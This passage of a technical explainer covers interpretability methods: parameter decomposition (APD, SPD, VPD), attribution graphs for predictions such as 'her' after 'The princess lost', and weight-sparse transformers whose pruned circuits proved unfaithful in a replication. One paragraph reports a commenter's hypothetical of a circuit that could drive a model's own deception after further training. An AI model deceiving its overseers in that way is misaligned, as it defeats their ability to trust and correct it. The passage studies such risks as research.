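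They also describe a deliberately useless decomposition. It has one component for each training input, and that component's weights alone reproduce the model's output on that input. The component has causal importance 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. One further component, which no input needs, makes the components sum to the model's weights. The decomposition is exact, needs only one component per input, and reproduces the model's output on every training input. But it is only a lookup table of the training data, which can be built without looking inside the model, and it gives no information about new inputs.

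A model with a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, shows the flaw. Its weight can be split into a part of 2 for each of three training inputs and a fourth part of −4, which sum to 2. On the first input, keeping only that input's part gives the right answer. So does keeping all four parts, or shrinking the other three by the same proportion, because those three cancel out ($2 + 2 - 4 = 0$). But keeping the first two parts and removing the others gives a weight of 4, which makes the output twice what it should be. The fault appears only when the unneeded parts have different masks.

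A decomposition that passes this stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of parts accounts for the output on input A and another set for the output on input B. Running the model with both sets must still give the right output on A, because B's set only adds parts that A doesn't need, and the same holds for B. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to work up from explaining single prompts to explaining whole behaviours this way.

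The requirement also limits what the large causal importance network can do. A commenter on the APD announcement worried that learned masks might find mechanisms the model does not have, as can happen when researchers search for circuits. Apollo Research replied that the masks can't perform any of the model's computation if the output has to stay the same everywhere between the predicted masks and no masking at all. Bushnaq and colleagues report that without this condition, when training uses the predicted importances themselves as masks, it can easily reach almost perfect outputs without capturing more of the model's computation. Trained decompositions satisfy the condition only approximately, so it makes invented mechanisms less likely but does not rule them out.

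Redundant parts, such as a name mover and the backup heads that compensate for it, are a harder case. If a later part makes up for whatever an earlier one fails to add, removing both changes the output, but keeping either is enough to preserve it. The minimality losses favour marking only one of them as important, so the causal importances could show a single route where the model has two. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues noted that, with self-repair, removing a subcomponent that counts as causally important may leave the output intact.

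### Choosing the settings

The two most important measurements of a decomposition are its error under a new adversary not used in training and the average number of subcomponents the model needs at each position. Either is easy to keep low alone, since marking every subcomponent as important leaves the adversary only the small remainder to remove, and marking none brings the count to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend that the new adversary use the same $r$ for every text in a batch, so that it exposes systematic flaws instead of noise in one example. The average count should be well below the rank of the original matrices.

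| Setting | Advice | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subcomponents | More than the model needs, but within about a factor of two | No clear gap between used and unused subcomponents |
| Importance penalty | Tune for each model | Too high: wrong outputs. Too low: too many subcomponents needed at once |
| Frequency penalty | Start at half the importance penalty | Too low: fewer subcomponents, with several unrelated jobs each |
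| Adversary in training | Three adjustments per step, perhaps more for deep models | A new adversary finds much larger errors than the one used in training |
| Remainder penalty | Raise by factors of ten | Too low: the output is wrong even with every subcomponent fully present |

The importance penalty is usually one of the most sensitive settings. On the network that computes 100 functions, SPD with a low penalty marked many subcomponents of the input matrix as important for a single function. With a high penalty, SPD split the output matrix into about one piece per function, much as APD did. Causal importances far below 1 and poor reconstruction of the output suggested that this high-penalty result was wrong, though someone who expected one mechanism per function might accept it.

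The penalty was only partly responsible for the false splitting. SPD also allowed masks to go slightly below zero, so that subcomponents wouldn't get stuck at zero importance. The larger group later found that most of the false splitting disappears when masks cannot be negative. The training procedure can therefore produce a bad decomposition even when the underlying idea is sound.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

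A subcomponent has one reading direction and one writing direction, but a computation may need several of each. In another toy network, Bushnaq and colleagues placed a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, between two other matrices. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents for the identity matrix but used only two, which added up to it. Many other pairs would have added up to the same matrix, so the two subcomponents are meaningful only together, as one component.

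This result also supports the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. A transcoder that imitates a linear map can keep learning narrower features as it grows. With parameter decomposition, extra pieces would have to add up to the original matrix and be removable in any combination, which makes splitting difficult.

SPD left grouping to the researcher, who knew the right answer for the toy networks. VPD comes with a clustering procedure that minimises

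$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ the number of positions at which the model needs group $i$, and $r_i$ the number of subcomponents in it. The model needs a group whenever it needs any member. The first term is the number of bits it takes to name one group out of $k$, and the second stands for the amount of weight data someone has to inspect. The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group, repeatedly merges pairs, mostly those that reduce the cost most, and goes back to the point where further merging stopped helping.

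The setting $\alpha$ decides how often two subcomponents must be needed together before they merge. For two that are needed equally often, merging lowers the cost roughly when

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the share of positions needing one that also need the other. With 1,024 groups and $\alpha = 5$, they merge if $q$ is above 50%. With $\alpha = 45$, they merge only above 90%. A low value therefore risks joining computations that merely tend to occur in the same text, and a high value risks leaving one computation in pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully. They rarely used the groups, because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own.

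Clustering also relies only on which subcomponents the model needs at the same position. An induction head forms its query at the current token and its key at an earlier one, so clustering may never join the query and key pieces. It could also separate pieces of a general operation. For example, the weights that copy "Mary" and those that copy "drink" are seldom needed together, even if both belong to one copying mechanism.

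Grouping parts into components only after training can also make the removal test too strict. VPD has no groups during training, so it masks the parts that add +1 and −1 separately. If they belonged to one component, they would share a mask, and the shift would be $m - m = 0$ at any mask strength $m$. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether this matters in practice, but suggest that future methods could cluster during training.

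### Whether the premises hold

Splitting a model's parameters into components assumes that the model's separate computations correspond to terms in a sum that equals its weights. The sum itself adds no assumption, because any list of weights can be written as one. Apollo Research argued that theoretical work on superposition supports the assumption. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, but the number of rank-one circuits it can hold appears to grow only in proportion to its number of parameters. Requiring the components to add up to the weights should therefore still allow enough components for all the model's mechanisms. A commenter pointed to research on task arithmetic, which combines weight changes from different training runs by adding them. Apollo Research agreed that this research suggests weights combine linearly, but noted that it concerns editing models and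 comparing similar ones, not splitting a single model.

The effects of the parts may not add, even if their weights do. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where one part supplies $a = 1$ and another supplies $b = 1$. The neuron's value is 1 with both parts and 0 with either alone. Causal importance correctly marks both parts as needed, but a list of needed parts doesn't show that the neuron is active only when both are present. A parameter-level explanation also has to describe such interactions.

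Researchers also have to choose what "removing" a part means. All three methods shrink its weights towards zero. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it an advantage that this avoids choosing a baseline activation, such as the average output Wang and colleagues used for heads. But zero is itself a baseline for weights, and a commenter on the APD announcement suggested replacing removed weights with random values like those a model has before training. The commenter had no firm argument that this would work better.

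Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a model uses only some of its mechanisms at a time, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. This is reasonable because weights have no effect when the input has no component in the direction they read, and a ReLU neuron at zero passes nothing on. In the language model, VPD marked about 2% of the subcomponents in use as needed at an average position. But the training losses reward marking few subcomponents as needed, and the masked model predicts text less well than the original, so the 2% figure partly reflects how much error the researchers accept.

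Subcomponents also vary in how much they are needed. In a model with superposition, even circuits that aren't in use add a little interference. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their importance network mostly sorts subcomponents into needed and unneeded, although the subcomponents' effects range from large to negligible. They propose predicting the level of detail at which each subcomponent begins to matter, so that a single decomposition could provide both a short approximate description and a longer, more accurate one.

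The weakest premise is that low rank and rare use indicate simplicity. An identity matrix only copies its input, yet it has the highest possible rank. A rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated computations, which is why VPD needed the frequency penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues justify that penalty by how precisely one would have to write down each subcomponent. A small error in a frequently needed subcomponent affects more outputs, so each time its use doubles, it needs a fixed amount of extra precision. This assumes that equal errors do about equal damage wherever a subcomponent is needed and none elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they chose the formula largely because it worked in experiments.

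A commenter asked why the description length in APD's argument should grow with a component's rank, since stating that a component is active takes one index and one strength whatever its rank. One of the researchers replied that the idea was to record a strength for every rank-one piece, but conceded that this part of the mathematics was still unsatisfying because nothing in the argument used those separate strengths. The clustering cost in VPD has a clearer reason for counting rank, since a person who wants to understand one output has to read the weights of every piece involved.

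That still measures the length of a list of weights. To understand a model, we need a short description of what those weights compute, including the nonlinear steps, and the shortest list may not lead to the shortest description. Bushnaq and colleagues call their losses proxies and see no reason to think they are the best ones. They consider it an open problem to find a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

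## Tracing one prediction through parameter components

Causal importances show which subcomponents a model needs at each token, but not how one subcomponent affects another. To turn a list of subcomponents into a circuit, researchers have to measure those effects and discard whatever doesn't affect the prediction they want to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for a few predictions of the four-layer language model they had decomposed. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. The model needs an average of 205 of these at each token position, so a five-word sentence involves hundreds.

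### Measuring direct effects

A subcomponent's activation is $a_c = V_c^\top x$, where $x$ is the vector entering its weight matrix and $V_c$ is the direction the subcomponent reads. The attribution from an earlier subcomponent $c'$ to a later one $c$ is

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}.$$

The derivative measures how sensitive the later activation is to the earlier one. Multiplying it by $a_{c'}$ estimates how much the earlier subcomponent contributed. The causal importance $g_{c'}$ removes earlier subcomponents that are unnecessary on this input.

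The star means the calculation stops gradients at every other subcomponent, which leaves only direct effects. Suppose raising $a_{c'}$ by 1 directly raises $a_c$ by 0.5. It also raises a third subcomponent's activation by 2, and each unit of that adds 3 to $a_c$. The ordinary derivative is $0.5 + 2 \times 3 = 6.5$, but the derivative with stopped gradients is 0.5. If $a_{c'} = 4$ and $g_{c'} = 1$, the attribution is 2, and the indirect influence appears on the edges to and from the third subcomponent. A direct effect can skip several layers through the residual stream.

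If only the residual stream lies between two subcomponents, the derivative is $V_c^\top U_{c'}$, setting normalisation aside. This is a virtual weight like those between transcoder features, except that it comes from pieces of the model's own matrices. Between a subcomponent of an MLP layer's $W_{in}$ and one of its $W_{out}$, the derivative also depends on the neurons:

$$\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}} = \sum_i V_{c,i}\;\phi'(z_i)\;U_{c',i}.$$

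Here $z_i$ is the input to neuron $i$, and $\phi'(z_i)$ is the slope of the nonlinear function at that point. The slope changes with the input, so this attribution is reliable only for inputs close to the one under study.

### Pruning to one prediction

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Many of the subcomponents it needs on this sentence serve other predictions, such as what follows "princess". To isolate the relevant ones, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and adjust only their causal importances, starting from the values the importance network predicts. They minimise

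$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{random} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_{adversarial} + 0.09\,L_{min},$$

where the two probabilities are those of "her" after "lost" under random and adversarial masks, and $L_{min}$ is the penalty on total causal importance.

The adversary can attack only subcomponents that the model needs somewhere on the prompt, and the others get random masks. If it could attack every subcomponent, it could exploit noise in thousands of inactive ones, because with a single prompt it doesn't have to use the same removals across a batch of texts.

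The researchers also pruned a second graph without random or adversarial masks, using the causal importances themselves as masks. This removes everything outside the graph completely and all at once. The two graphs gave "her" these probabilities:

| Pruning | Subcomponents kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
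| With importances as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

Both graphs can give "her" a higher probability than the model's 0.586, because the loss keeps falling as that probability rises. Pruning can therefore lower the loss by discarding subcomponents that make other words more likely. The researchers describe an alternative loss that measures how closely the graph matches the model's whole output distribution at that position, but their case studies target a single token.

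### Two pathways to "her"

The two largest positive contributions to "her" in the 150-part graph arrive by separate pathways. One carries information forward from "princess" (counting layers from zero):

1. The embedding of "princess" activates a subcomponent of $W_{in}$ in layer 0.
2. This activates a subcomponent of $W_{out}$ in the same layer, which responds to female names and text about women, but also to some unrelated text.
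3. In layer 3, a subcomponent of the value matrices reads the result at "princess".
4. A subcomponent of the output matrices receives it at "lost" and raises the logit of "her".

The model attends from "lost" to "princess" using query and key subcomponents that are active on almost every token. These subcomponents make the model attend to the previous token, whatever it is, so this attention isn't specific to gender. Removing the subcomponent in step 4 from the full model changed the top prediction to "his".

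The other pathway starts from the verb "lost". Subcomponents in layer 0 respond to it and activate two subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP, one in $W_{in}$ and one in $W_{out}$, which raise the logit of "her". The $W_{in}$ subcomponent's response to verbs depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is necessary on "do" and on the first "like", but not on the second. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this pathway as promoting object pronouns, although "her" is a possessive in the princess sentence.

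### Why six subcomponents are enough for the answer

The six-part graph contains the four subcomponents listed above and the pair in layer 2. These six also produce "her" on "The lady lost her crown", though its probability falls to 0.275 under random masks. They can do this without the rest of the model because removing everything outside the graph removes both the subcomponents that make other words more likely and the ones that suppress those words.

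Suppose the six subcomponents in the graph give "her" a logit lead of 4 over its only rival, which makes its probability 0.98. Two subcomponents outside the graph cancel each other, one adding 12 to the rival's logit and the other subtracting 12. If an adversary keeps the first and removes the second, "her" trails by 8 and its probability drops to about 0.0003. Pruning with random masks but no adversary did not prevent this problem. It kept 14 subcomponents, and adversarial masks again pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

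The six subcomponents also don't explain how the model attends to "princess", since none of them belongs to a query or key matrix. With only these six, unless bias terms contribute, every attention score should be zero and layer 3 would spread its attention evenly over "The", "princess" and "lost". Enough information from "princess" would still reach "lost" to produce the right answer, but the full model's attention favours the previous token.

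The graph with 150 subcomponents accounts better for what the model uses, but it still misses part of the computation, since its probability under adversarial masks is 0.443. The researchers think all 150 probably play some role, since pruning would otherwise have removed them. They explain the two main pathways and do not try to explain the rest.

They repeated the analysis on "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning kept 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess graph at the same positions. It kept the verb pathway but not the one carrying femaleness. Pruning without an adversary again kept six subcomponents, and with only those six, the model predicted "his" even on the princess prompt. The researchers suggest that male pronouns are the default unless something contradicts them. Removing the step 4 subcomponent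 on the princess prompt gives better evidence for this, because that experiment left the rest of the model intact.

### How attention layers combine to close a bracket

After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Adversarial pruning kept 158 subcomponents for this prediction, while pruning without random or adversarial masks kept 14. The graph with 158 subcomponents shows one attention layer using information from an earlier one.

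In layer 1, attention brings information about "<" to the position of "v", partly through general attention to previous tokens and partly through a key that responds to formatting boundaries. This information helps activate a layer 2 query that matches opening brackets and similar symbols. Layer 2 then attends back to "<" and brings over more detail about which bracket is open. This is Q-composition, but between subcomponents that can span several heads.

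Removing the graph's layer 1 output subcomponents at "v" from the full model reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Doing the same in layer 2 reduced it to 0.02, while the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer had the information about which kind.

When the researchers then removed the same layer 1 subcomponents from the pruned graph, the probability of ">" fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks, in line with the result for the full model. It stayed at about 1.000 with the importances as masks, which alone would suggest that layer 1 doesn't matter.

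Bushnaq and colleagues believe that many published circuits have the same weakness, because researchers often look for parts they can remove but don't test adversarial combinations of them. Their evidence, from a handful of prompts in one small model, is a good reason to retest other circuits but does not show how many would fail.

### How much robustness an explanation needs

The decomposition itself withstands only a limited search for damaging removals. The researchers tested it on 128 texts of 512 tokens with a new adversary, which could remove only what the importance network had marked as unneeded.

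| Adversary's optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 20 steps, the model's text is not yet complete nonsense. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a KL divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. By 160 steps, the altered model is much worse than this uniform model, because it assigns almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model.

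Bushnaq and colleagues want explanations to be robust so that researchers can combine those of separate prompts, but a completely robust explanation would have to withstand even attacks that exploit harmless interference. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each shift a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down, so that the effects cancel. An adversary that removes only the circuits pushing down raises the logit by 50. Marking all 10,000 circuits as needed would protect against this, but it would make the explanation far too long to be useful.

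Interference may still matter. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability publication, mentions a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If so, an explanation that leaves out interference may miss some of the model's failures.

The adversary in this test had to use the same removals on all 128 texts, so noise in one text is unlikely to explain the breakdown. However, the adversary could still adjust tens of thousands of values. The researchers suspect that training against better adversaries could make decompositions substantially more robust.

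Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the removals researchers are likely to make and the inputs they care about. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that the model needs only for biology. That choice is unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, it would probably do little damage on other texts. This is a sensible standard for editing, where researchers can test the removal they have in mind. It is less reassuring for combining many explanations, because researchers would have to try many sets of subcomponents without knowing which would fail. Bushnaq and colleagues say it remains unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

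### Why an attribution graph is not an algorithm

A robust attribution graph would still not be a computational graph, because nobody could calculate the model's output from it without the model itself.

For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ needs both inputs, while one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ needs only one. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, both neurons have a slope of 1, so the attributions from $a$ and $b$ are 1 in both cases and do not capture this difference. Gradients can also underestimate effects that pass through a saturated softmax, a concern that a commenter also raised about APD.

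Some steps would be fairly easy to add. Apart from normalisation, the activation of a query, key, value or $W_{in}$ subcomponent is a weighted sum of what earlier parts of the model wrote to the residual stream. Subcomponents of $W_{out}$ are harder, because each reads 3,072 neurons, and each neuron may respond to a combination of many $W_{in}$ subcomponents. Subcomponents of the attention output matrices come after a softmax, which also combines its inputs nonlinearly.

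Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect simpler interactions than this suggests. Strong interactions between unrelated circuits in the same MLP layer would cause errors, so training should discourage them. To look for such interactions, they gave each pair of $W_{in}$ subcomponents a score that combines how much their weights fall on the same neurons with how often the model needs both at once with large activations. A subcomponent has a score of 1 with itself.

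In layer 0, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high-scoring pairs were subcomponents of the same component, or included one of a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. This is encouraging, but the score is crude and does not measure whether an interaction affects the output.

Layer 1 had many more interactions, which the researchers take as a possible sign that VPD decomposed that layer poorly. Only 848 of its subcomponents were in use, compared with between 1,943 and 3,709 in each of the other layers. The details of the bracket circuit in layer 1 therefore deserve extra caution.

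### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent does what researchers think it does, they should be able to change the model's behaviour by rewriting it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They looked for subcomponents that respond to a colon only when it begins an emoticon, because linking every ":" to "o" would also affect colons used for other purposes.

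They found six subcomponents in the layer 2 $W_{out}$ that respond to the first characters of emoticons and respond little or not at all elsewhere. They chose one and kept the direction it reads, $V_c$, but replaced the direction it writes, $U_c$:

$$W' = W - \left(U_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right) V_c^\top.$$

Here $u_o$ is the unembedding direction for the token "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The new write direction is $-\alpha\, u_o / \lVert u_o \rVert$, with a minus sign because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons. For example, with an activation of −2 and $\alpha = 3$, the edited subcomponent adds a vector of length 6 in the direction of $u_o$, which raises the logit of "o".

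The researchers compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adds a trained low-rank matrix to an existing one. They trained LoRAs for the same weight matrix on either 10 or 947 examples. Each example contained the start of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded predicting "o" after the emoticon's first character and penalised changes to other predictions.

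The researchers measured side effects by calculating the KL divergence from the original model, both over the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon's first character and over text from the whole dataset wherever the model does not need the chosen subcomponent. They compared these side effects with the probability each method gave to "o".

| Comparison with the hand edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
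|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | LoRA better | Hand edit better |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The hand edit did what the researchers intended, which supports their interpretation of the subcomponent. But they chose this case because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the result is little evidence of how often such edits would work. They also used the chosen subcomponent's causal importance to find the emoticons for both training and testing, so neither method would have been penalized for failing on emoticons that this subcomponent misses.

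The edit was the first interpretable technique the researchers tried, and they think a write direction that disturbs layer 3 less might work better. They think the approach is most promising when labelled examples are scarce or when people need to understand what an edit changes. The hand edit needed no training examples of its own, but it required first decomposing the model, which is a much larger job.

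### Circuits that are active most of the time

Emoticons suit parameter decomposition because they are rare. A commenter on the announcement of VPD argued that the most important circuits are probably useful on many tokens. For example, a circuit that helps a deceptive character avoid getting caught might be active fairly rarely on pretraining text, but if it also drove the model's own deception, it would be active much more often after further training. The commenter saw no clear way around this problem.

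One of the researchers replied that VPD can find subcomponents the model needs almost everywhere. For instance, it captures general attention to the previous token with one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The princess graph supports this, since it also relies on queries and keys that are nearly always active.

The researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position. In theory, separating two very common circuits should still lower the training loss unless they are always active together, but the researcher did not know whether the current method could separate them in practice.

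## Training or refitting models so that most weights are zero

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the tangled weights of a trained model. Another approach is to train the model so that most of its weights are zero, which leaves far fewer connections to explain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers that predict Python code. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

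### Keeping only the largest weights

Training proceeds as usual, except that after each update it keeps only a fixed number of entries in a matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. If the limit is two entries and an update produces 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, only 0.9 and −0.7 are kept. The model starts out dense, and the limit usually falls to the target over the first half of training. Entries set to zero still receive updates, so one can become nonzero again if its absolute value exceeds that of an entry that had been kept.

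When most weights are zero, each neuron can read only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so it can make little use of a concept spread over hundreds of them. The constraint therefore favors representing each concept in few coordinates. Most of the models have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and attention heads that use 16 dimensions internally. Wherever a layer reads, writes or computes something, only the largest quarter of the activations stay nonzero.

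One part of the model remains dense, a table that adjusts the next-token logits based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues accept it because its meaning is simple and because the sparse weights then don't have to encode which tokens usually follow which.

### Pruning the model to one task

To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each offer two possible completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learn a number for every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a coordinate that a layer reads or writes), and the node stays if its number is positive. They adjust these numbers to minimise

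$$\text{task loss} + c \times \text{number of nodes kept},$$

where $c$ sets the price of a node and pruned nodes stay frozen at their average activations. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right completion. The same nodes have to work on every prompt and at every position, so the result describes a whole task, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt.

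At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so by this test the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by counting edges, which favours sparse models. If 10 nodes feed 10 others, a dense model has 100 edges between them because none of its weights are zero. A sparse model with the same nodes might have five. Some of the 16-fold difference could therefore come directly from the training rule, without any improvement in how the model organises its computation.

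### Closing a quoted string

In the string-closing task, the prompt opens a string with a round bracket and a quotation mark, which together form one token. The model has to close the string with the same kind of mark. The circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges works as follows:

1. The first MLP layer uses two neurons to turn the token's embedding into two signals. One, on channel 985, is positive for both kinds of mark and so detects an opening quotation mark. The other, on channel 460, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
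2. In layer 10, head 82 reads the detector signal into a key channel and the type signal into a value channel.
3. At the last token, the query has a constant positive value. The head therefore attends to the position with the largest key, which is the opening quotation mark.
4. The head copies the value from that position into the residual stream, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

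Suppose the scaled attention score is 8 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at the other 19 positions. The opening mark then gets 99.4% of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the value at every other position is 0, the head outputs about 0.99 for a double mark and −0.99 for a single one.

Replacing the query with a constant across the whole training distribution raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero, so a constant is a good approximation but not an exact one. On ordinary code, one coordinate the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero outside strings. Gao and colleagues chose this example because it was unusually clean.

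For this small behaviour, the account explains what makes a key attract attention and which part of the value carries the answer, which Wang and colleagues did not explain for the name movers. The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, of which the task uses 9. The other 32 may do something on other text, but the drawing does not show what.

### Counting brackets, and a failure the circuit predicted

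Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three coordinates of the stream, and a value channel of head 125 in layer 2 adds them up. This head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every position and averages the bracket signal. It writes the result to coordinate 1249, which represents how deeply the list is nested.

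Head 80 in layer 4 then turns this average into a yes-or-no decision. It uses an attention sink, a learned constant $\sigma$ that competes with the real tokens for attention. If $s_k$ is the score at position $k$, the share of attention that goes to the text is

$$\frac{\sum_k e^{s_k}}{e^{\sigma} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The nesting signal enters through the query, so a larger signal raises the scores. If 10 text tokens each score 6 below the sink, together they get about 2% of the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If they each score 6 above it, they get more than 99.9% and the head promotes the double bracket.

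A circuit that averages over the text should fail in predictable ways. Suppose the bracket signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.1 for one opening bracket and 0.2 for two, so a threshold of 0.15 separates the cases. If the text with two opening brackets continues to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly predict a single bracket. Gao and colleagues found that long nested lists caused this error in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar capability.

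This is better evidence for the circuit than its task loss, because the researchers predicted the errors from the mechanism and then found them in the unpruned model. But the circuit diagram is simpler than the model, because they removed some parts by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. For example, attention in layer 3 also adds to the nesting signal, which they treated as redundant amplification. Removing that contribution raised the loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a multiple of layer 2's output raised the loss by only 0.0007. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition.

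A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its value. When the name appears again, a later head finds that token by matching the name, and copies the value forward. This resembles an induction head, except that the model retrieves the token marked with the name. The researchers picked the three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They think someone could find the string circuit without task prompts, but that the other two would be hard to trace that way.

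### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellows program repeated the method on models trained on simple English stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a simplified version of the two-name task, and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, even when the researcher counted nodes instead of edges. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but several experiments suggested that the models did not use them.

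One experiment tested pruning on a task the model had never learned. The circuit had to predict "is" instead of "he" after a male name, and "when" instead of "she" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for the target word. A circuit for the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but a method that only revealed existing computations should have failed on that task.

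Another pruned circuit left out a head's strong attention from the last token to the name, which the full model uses. The circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still got the right answer because its value nodes were active almost only on names. The six-part graph for "her" in Bushnaq and colleagues' model probably relied on a similar shortcut.

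A node's meaning could also differ between the pruned circuit and the full model. One node distinguished questions from other sentences in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question.

The experiment on generalisation shows most clearly that a pruned circuit can fail on prompts the full model usually gets right. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the right answer is the pronoun for the first name. Pruning used only prompts in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could find the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs,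 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero when the names had the same gender.

Normalisation accounts for some of the problem because it amplifies what remains after pruning, just as it does when researchers ablate a single head. When the researcher held the normalisation at its original strength, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so the change does not reliably solve the problem.

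The researcher concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself. The results also do not apply directly to the original circuits, because Gao and colleagues replaced removed activations with averages, while most of the replication used zeros to get smaller circuits. When the replication used averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes, and the researcher suspected that those larger circuits might have been more faithful.

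A commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported seeing the same failure and recommended random or adversarial removals, as in VPD. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that freezing nodes at their averages is a weaker test than replacing them with values from other text, which was much harder for their circuits to pass. Of their examples, the bracket circuit best withstands this criticism because predictions based on it held in the whole model.

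### Looking for one description per weight

Studying single weights avoids the pruning problem, since it requires neither a task nor a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could say when a weight matters across a model's training distribution. For each sampled weight in the MLP layers, they did the following:

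1. Set the weight to zero and measure the KL divergence from the original model at every token.
2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total divergence, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Ask a language model for 100 short Python functions that describe these positions, such as one that checks whether the token is "import" or "from".
4. Score each function, keep the best, and test it on text that the language model has not seen.

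The score depends on two partial ablations. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{off}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight works only where function $f$ is true, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{off} - L_0}.$$

The inverse is the same quantity, computed with the weight active only where $f$ is false. Suppose the original loss is 2.0000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. Restoring the weight only where $f$ is true lowers the loss to 2.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where $f$ is false gives 2.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8, and a weight passes with a score of at least 0.75. A function that is always true would score 1, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any function that is true at more than half of all positions.

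They tested Gao and colleagues' code model, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The percentages refer to nonzero weights.

| Model | Pass on one unseen text sample | Pass reliably on ten more |
|---|---|---|
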